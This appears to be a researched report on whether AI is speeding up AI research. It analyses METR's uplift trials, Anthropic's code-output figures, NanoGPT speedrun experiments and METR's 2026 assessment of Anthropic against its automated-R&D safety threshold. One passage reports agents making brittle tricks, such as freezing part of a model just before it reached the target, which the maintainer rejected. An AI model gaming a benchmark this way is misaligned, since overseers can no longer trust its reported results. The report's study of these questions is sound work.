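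The longer tasks in the November update raise this ceiling, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR also added a few tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is progress, but METR can't calculate a doubling time from a few tasks scored by opinion.

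### The jump to Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview prompted an argument in spring 2026 about whether one big jump in capabilities was the start of a faster trend. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, two months after releasing Opus 4.6 on 5 February. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the gap between the two models looked like six months of progress.

The estimated speed-up depended on where the new trend began. Anthropic calculated that the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9, if the trend began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, if it began with Opus 4.6. The larger estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, so a slightly weaker model or a release two months later would have changed it substantially.

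Todd thought the jump was probably a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large, and a company can't enlarge its models that quickly every two months. Todd found two other explanations less plausible but could not rule them out, and they would have mattered more for the future. Models might have learned general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast. Anthropic credited human research done without much help from AI.

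Some evidence supported the catching-up explanation. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos Preview was roughly on the existing trend. Todd attributed this to Anthropic's index containing more programming and agent tasks. A reader pointed out that the converted chart used Anthropic's own scores and differed mainly in including models from OpenAI and Google. So Mythos Preview could be far above Anthropic's earlier trend and still be close to the trend for the whole industry.

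Todd suggested waiting to see whether the next one or two releases were also above the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old AECI line, which made it look more likely that Mythos Preview was a one-off. Later models pointed to a faster pace instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models could still fit a single step up at Mythos Preview followed by the old pace, but says that its unreleased models cannot. With those included, AECI has been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Todd was right that it was too early to tell in the spring, because the data available then could not have shown this.

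### Reasons the faster pace might not last

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that the trend had sped up because the early growth of reinforcement learning took little computing power. It predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once the technique used a large share of the computing power available. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years multiplies the time horizon by about 116, compared with 11 at the old rate. If growth then returned to the old rate, models would stay about two years ahead of the old trend.

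The November estimate of 3.6 months shows no sign of that slowdown yet. Reinforcement learning also seems to have worked more gradually than some people expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that scaling it up might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. He estimated that the doubling time had shortened from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, without any very large jumps. The explanation may still be right about the start of the acceleration, but it fits the past year less well.

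Combining companies' figures can also produce acceleration. Todd noticed that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing steadily at three to four times a year, and Anthropic at about ten. Suppose a company with revenue of 90 grows 3.5-fold every year and a rival with revenue of 10 grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold, then 5.1-fold, then 6.6-fold, although neither company has sped up. Capability records can likewise accelerate when a faster-improving developer takes the lead, as in Bostrom's example of a program with two components.

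Developers may also have tuned their models to the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Faisal reports a larger gap, which the investor Ramez Naam calculated from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At 80% reliability, models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

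These results show that benchmark scores overstate what models can do at work. They are weaker evidence about whether progress has sped up, because models' performance at work could be far below their benchmark scores and still be improving just as fast. Settling whether progress has sped up would take several years of results on the same realistic tasks. Some gains on checkable tasks still matter directly for research feedback, however. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because of its results on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and making training cheaper is part of AI research.

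### Subtracting the inputs

Even if the acceleration is real and general, it doesn't show whether returns are diminishing or accelerating, because the companies have also been using more resources every year. Historically, the computing power behind leading models has grown three- to fourfold a year. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 imply that its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold.

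These series stop before the period that matters most. Anthropic showed METR its 2026 figures for training compute, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Spending is also becoming a worse guide to the number of chips. Todd reports that renting compute used to get about 30% cheaper each year, but prices rose by about 30% in the four months before he wrote. If spending grows 3.7-fold, a company gets 5.3 times as much compute when prices fall by 30%, but only 2.8 times as much when they rise by 30%.

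The older rates can illustrate the subtraction. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling effective compute adds seven ECI points, so a pace of 15 points a year means about 3.4 doublings of effective compute a year. If training compute accounts for 1.8 of them, software accounts for the other 1.6. Dividing 1.6 by the yearly doublings of cumulative research effort, about 1.7, gives r. Now suppose the pace doubles to 30 points a year.

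| ECI points a year | Doublings of training compute | Doublings of software efficiency | Doublings of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |

The last four rows would produce the same graph of capabilities. In one, the company bought far more chips. In another, each doubling of research effort yielded three times as much as before. In the bottom row, returns fell by about a third, but effort grew so quickly that progress still doubled.

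The conversion from ECI points to effective compute is rough. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by only about 8 points a year before 2024. At seven points per tripling, effective compute grew 3.5-fold a year, which growth in training compute could explain by itself. That would mean software contributed almost nothing, contrary to nearly every other study. Probably either a point was harder to gain in those years, or reasoning models raised scores in a way that the old relation doesn't capture.

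If the compute trend has not changed, software must improve about three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets 2.5 to 3 times with similar reasoning, and adds that this pace is hard to sustain. Researchers who make discoveries faster also use up the easier ideas faster, so the labour behind each year's progress has to grow more quickly than it used to. Companies are still hiring at roughly the old rate, so most of the additional labour would have to come from AI.

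## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a person gets done. A programmer who uses AI to finish a two-hour task in one hour has an uplift of 2. The most reliable way to measure uplift is to randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then compare how long the two sets of tasks take.

### A randomised trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which METR ran with sixteen developers between February and June 2025. The developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether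 they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, so there was unusually little an assistant could add. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help a lot on small or unfamiliar projects.

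Earlier studies found gains from AI, but many used artificial exercises or counted lines of code, which can rise without more work getting done. This trial avoided both problems because the developers chose real tasks before the random assignment. Its 19% result comes from models that are now long out of date. The gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured times matters more today, because most of the later evidence relies on what people believe.

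### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the 57 developers had also taken part in the first trial. METR published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
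| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. But METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial increasingly missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

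A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers keep even a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Across all ten, AI would save 27.5% of the time. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

Developers also could no longer say how long a task had taken, because they would start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they waited. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and started redesigning the study. It gets harder to find people willing to work without AI for comparison as AI becomes more useful.

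### Faster work and more valuable work

Timing tasks accurately would not fully show how much AI speeds people up, because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they choose now, and uplift in the value of their work.

Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and finishes four documents and four code changes, which take an hour each. AI then makes the code changes twice as fast, so the engineer finishes four documents and eight code changes. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in value should lie between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift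 of 1.41.

The three measures differ more as AI gets better at one task. In METR's second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Uplift | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On the old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| In value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| On the new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

METR's researchers use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. For example, an agent might take an hour to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher a week by hand. The researcher would never have spent a week on it, so counting the difference as time saved overstates the uplift. The ordering in the table also depends on people dividing their time sensibly, which is doubtful when they misjudge how much AI helps.

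METR distinguished speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about how much AI multiplied the value of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2. Respondents estimated that this multiplier had been 1.3 a year earlier and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

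There are good reasons to think these answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In the first trial, developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. If today's users made the same error, a reported uplift of 2 would be a true uplift of about 1.3. The error may have changed since then, because people now have far more experience with much better tools.

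### Eight times as much code

The largest published figure comes from Anthropic, one of the companies building frontier models. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, reported that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much finished code a day to its shared code base as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without accounting for their quality.

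The post also gives an example of work that makes uplift hard to interpret. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the four-year estimate is a poor measure of their value.

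Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that eight times as much code nevertheless implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers at Anthropic. The simplest version of the argument uses this formula:

uplift = (increase in code)^s × (increase in other work)^(1 − s)

Here s is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If s is one half and they do no more of their other work than before, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

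The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The elasticity is lower if extra code is worth little without extra thinking, but Kwa found that a lower value changes the estimated uplift surprisingly little, given that code output rose eightfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
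|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the top row, researchers shift their time away from coding because more code alone helps them little. To still produce eight times as much code, they need coding to be 23 times as fast, a speed-up that frees a lot of time for other work. In the bottom row, they spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code.

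The result is more sensitive to the other assumptions. Kwa set s at one half because that was roughly the median answer among people he asked. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the uplift would be about 1.9. The formula also treats every line of code as equally useful and assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, but some may divide it differently because they enjoy working with agents.

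AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's first trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Kwa corrected for this and also accounted for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it nearly worthless. That would leave around 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6.

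Kwa reasonably replies that AI code probably did not become three times as wordy in six months. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level within two quarters. Assuming no progress on other work is also pessimistic. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.83 figure would become 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

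The argument makes an uplift around 2 plausible, but Rush's discounts, which are not extreme, would bring it well below that. Even Kwa's figure of 2.5 would weaken the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. Over the same 16 ECI points, an uplift of 2.5 comes to about 6% more research per point, instead of 9%. Self-sustaining acceleration would need about 15%, or 7% on the most favourable estimate of software progress.

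Records from OpenAI also suggest that AI is speeding up engineers more than before. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an engineer without AI would need for each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Among Codex's 41 main contributors, 2% of individual working days (about two out of 101) contained more than 24 hours' worth of such work in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 8% a year later. The three models' estimates often differed by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on the time saved, since the engineers would have built less without AI.

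### Who made the NanoGPT records

Unlike code and survey answers, which measure activity, the NanoGPT speedrun measures results. It is a contest to train a small language model quickly, and every record comes with its code. In April 2026, METR classified 77 records from the previous two years, which had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

Most of the speed-up came from ideas that already existed elsewhere. Techniques contestants imported directly made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas they adapted gave a further factor of 3.0, and new inventions gave another 1.6. Inventions became more common as the contest caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That invention was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers of much larger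 models later adopted.

Each of the four records credited to AI agents also had a human partner. METR judged none of the ideas to be deep, but they looked much like recent human contributions, so four cases can't show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One agent found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error people had missed for months. The available information doesn't show how much the human partners guided the agents, how much computing power the agents used or how many attempts failed.

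### Whether the improvements shrank

The speedrun also offers a small test of diminishing returns. In July 2026, METR estimated the human work behind each record by interviewing two leading contestants and asking an AI model to judge the code. Before about the nineteenth record, a 1% improvement cost around $200 of labour. Since then, it has cost the $2,500 given earlier, or 16 hours at $150 an hour.

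Much of that jump reflects the move from imported ideas to new ones. An imported idea took roughly two hours for each 1% gain, because somebody else had already done the research, and a new idea took about eight times as long. The early figure therefore leaves out most of the work behind those gains.

More surprisingly, the effort needed to cut another 1% from training time hardly changed after the jump, as that time fell from about three minutes to one and a half. A 1% cut did save fewer seconds, 1.8 at three minutes and 0.9 at one and a half. But the standard model of research uses percentage gains, and a constant effort per 1% means that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, was close to zero over this range. With β at zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep improving the program at a steady percentage rate.

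The effort needed for each improvement did not visibly rise as speed doubled, but METR doubts that this would continue over a wider range, and the evidence is thin. The two contestants estimated their hours for just six records, and the AI judge's estimates matched theirs only weakly. The contestants said that their tools and intuitions had improved while the remaining ideas became scarcer, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Outside research may also have kept supplying ideas without adding to the contestants' hours. Still, this is one of the few cases where people have tried to estimate the effort behind each improvement.

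### How far an agent's budget goes

In the same July note, METR proposed a way to compare agents with people on such problems. An agent often makes quick progress at first and then stalls, while people keep finding improvements. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the two achieve the same amount. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below it and less on budgets above it. For example, if an agent has gained 1.2% after spending $3,000, and people charge $2,500 for each 1%, the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, because that amount would also buy a 1.2% gain from people.

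METR started six models from the contest's 78th record, which trained in about 86 seconds, and gave each up to $10,000 and five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons ranging from $600 to $3,300, the highest being Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.5's was $2,300. The real speed-ups were about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8. People had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest since it began.

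The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for roughly half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data. Some rejected changes were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Running experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of what the agents spent, and METR thinks its setup was wasteful. But even if the experiments had been free, the same runs would have produced the same small improvements.

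Agents do far better when the starting program leaves more room for improvement. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is far more than the 1.5% gain on the speedrun, mostly because people had already done much more work on the speedrun. An agent's score on a fresh problem is therefore a poor guide to how much it can improve a company's well-optimised training program.

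GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were the newest models in METR's test. The company Prime Intellect has tested later ones, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, on a related track of the contest, in which contestants try to reduce the number of training steps. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments, and Opus reached 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. People later got the count down to 2,600. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then tested 18 models without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps.

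| Model | Best result in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

These differences are large for models released within months of each other, although results varied a lot between runs and some models ran for longer. Most of the models had similar ideas, but the best models retested weak results instead of discarding them and returned to old ideas after the program had changed. No model found a fundamentally new method or matched the human record, so the experiment shows agents rapidly catching up to the best human work, but not how quickly they could move past it.

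Public records elsewhere did not show much acceleration either by August 2026, when METR (2026) compared rates of discovery in several fields. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. In OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, they rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. But none of seven long-running records of better algorithms, including NanoGPT and the chess program Stockfish, showed a clear acceleration. AI companies may be keeping such discoveries secret, and people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. Even so, if AI had already made all algorithm research several times as productive, some sign should probably have appeared in public.

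### From code to capability

AI usually speeds up coding more than it speeds up research as a whole, and research more than capability progress. Coding is only part of a researcher's work, and research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI tools do not supply. Capability progress comes partly from companies training on more chips, which would happen even if AI did not speed up research.

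For the second step, Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. For the last step, suppose that faster research speeds up only software progress, and that software accounts for half of capability progress, as Davidson and Houlden assumed. Capability progress is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.77, or about 1.4, times as fast.

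| What increases | Factor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | 8 | |
| One researcher's output | 2.8 | Half the work was coding, and nothing else got faster |
| Pace of research | 1.8 | Labour has a weight of 0.55, and compute is fixed |
| Pace of capability progress | 1.4 | Software accounts for half of progress |

So an eightfold increase in code is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. By the same formula, the pace of research doubles only when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

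For the estimate in the previous section, Cotra worked in the opposite direction, from capability back to labour, so a modest acceleration in capability can imply a large uplift. Capability can also accelerate without any uplift. If a company's compute triples in a year, the same formula gives it about 1.6 times the effective research input even if its staff are no more productive. Gains in capability also come later than uplift, because engineers notice a better coding tool within days, but an algorithm they discover with it raises capability only after the company has trained a new model.

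## The 2026 assessment of Anthropic and the forecasts that followed

Outsiders can't easily tell whether uplift has sped up progress, because a company uses its newest models internally before anyone else sees them. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records to find out. METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Within days, some forecasters brought forward the dates when they expect AI to take over AI research.

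### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The material also included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR that Mowshowitz quotes. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

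METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse requests for data and remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to calculate r, the return to research. It also includes key intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR thought that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

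The access had other limits. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These are reasons for some caution, but none points to a particular error.

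### Twice the pace, give or take a lot

Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is unsure how far the result applies to other work.

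The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. These gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

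The assumption matters because a score doesn't show how hard the last few tasks were. Suppose one model solves 80 tasks out of 100 and its successor solves 90. The successor is a little better if the ten extra tasks are only slightly harder than the others, but a lot better if they are far harder. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so each new model's score depends more and more on a few hard tasks.

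When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Similarly, in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's own trend but close to the industry's. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. For judging AI progress in general, the 1.4 figure is at least as important as the 1.9.

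The unreleased models are the strongest evidence for a lasting change, because they don't fit a single jump at Mythos Preview. METR dated each one by when most of Anthropic's staff could use it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate, published in its account of a Haiku model, was about 1.7 times. The newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

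METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That leaves two of the earlier explanations for a doubled pace: better returns to research, or much more research.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks that other factors played a large part when the faster trend began in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

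The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not the whole pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI on its own would then have raised the pace to 1.72 times what it was before. The table gives the result for other values.

| Overall pace, compared with before | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of what would not surprise METR) | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
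| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 (high end) | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

Nearly all of the discussion since November has used a figure of 1.7 or 2 for how much AI speeds up progress. Values around 1.3 are also consistent with what METR published, and would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

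For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life" in that direction.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the removed evidence, calculated how much more.

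She starts from the earlier figure that, if training compute stays on its old trend, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that benchmark scores rise by the same amount with every doubling of effective compute.

Next she assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and that the compute has kept to its earlier trend. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Other assumptions about the two inputs give different answers.

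| How labour and compute combine | Labour needed for software progress 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, easy to substitute (σ = 2) | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 (σ = 1) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Equal weights (σ = 1), Cotra's assumption | 4 | 9 |
| Equal weights, harder to substitute (σ = 0.83) | 4.5 | 12 |
| Equal weights, hard to substitute (σ = 0.67) | 5.8 | 42 |
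| Labour has a weight of one-third (σ = 1) | 8 | 27 |

Only the lower end of the range is fairly stable. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, tripling the pace of software progress takes an enormous amount of extra labour, which makes it harder to believe that AI caused the whole speed-up.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. If hiring continues at roughly the old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the uplift needed is about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

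How quickly the requirement grows depends on r. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and now improves 2.5 times as fast, which makes it rise about 16-fold a year. With Cotra's equal weights and no duplicated effort, labour has to exceed its old trend by these factors:

| r | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 32 | 170 | 4,600 |
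| 1 | 6 | 14 | 32 | 170 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

If r is 1, which is close to many historical estimates, an uplift of 10 is enough for only about two months of the faster pace. So either AI has been the main cause of that pace for only a short time, or research returns at Anthropic are well above the historical estimates, or other inputs grew faster too. METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 supports the first explanation, and the account of the researcher who credited hiring supports the third.

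Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted by adding emoji to messages, and people have misjudged their own speed before. A few months earlier, Kwa had used code output to estimate an uplift of about 2.5. With Cotra's equal weights and software supplying half of progress, that uplift makes capability progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

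An uplift of 10 speeds up research more than a staff ten times as large would. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. She also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if the uplift keeps growing as fast as the table requires, which one year's average pace cannot show.

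### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic has its own reasons to measure the pace of capability progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold for AI-automated research in the company's safety policy. Anthropic reaches this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of capability progress, provided that several conditions hold.

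Anthropic has to compare the pace of progress both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest extended progress before AI contributed much. The second comparison is stricter than METR's. For example, if AECI used to rise by 15 points a year on average and 18 in its best long stretch, a pace of 28.5 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the best. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

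In April 2026, Anthropic considered AI's effect well short of a doubling, but its view changed quickly. The public version of its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

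METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by that date, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

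METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR found in the autumn.

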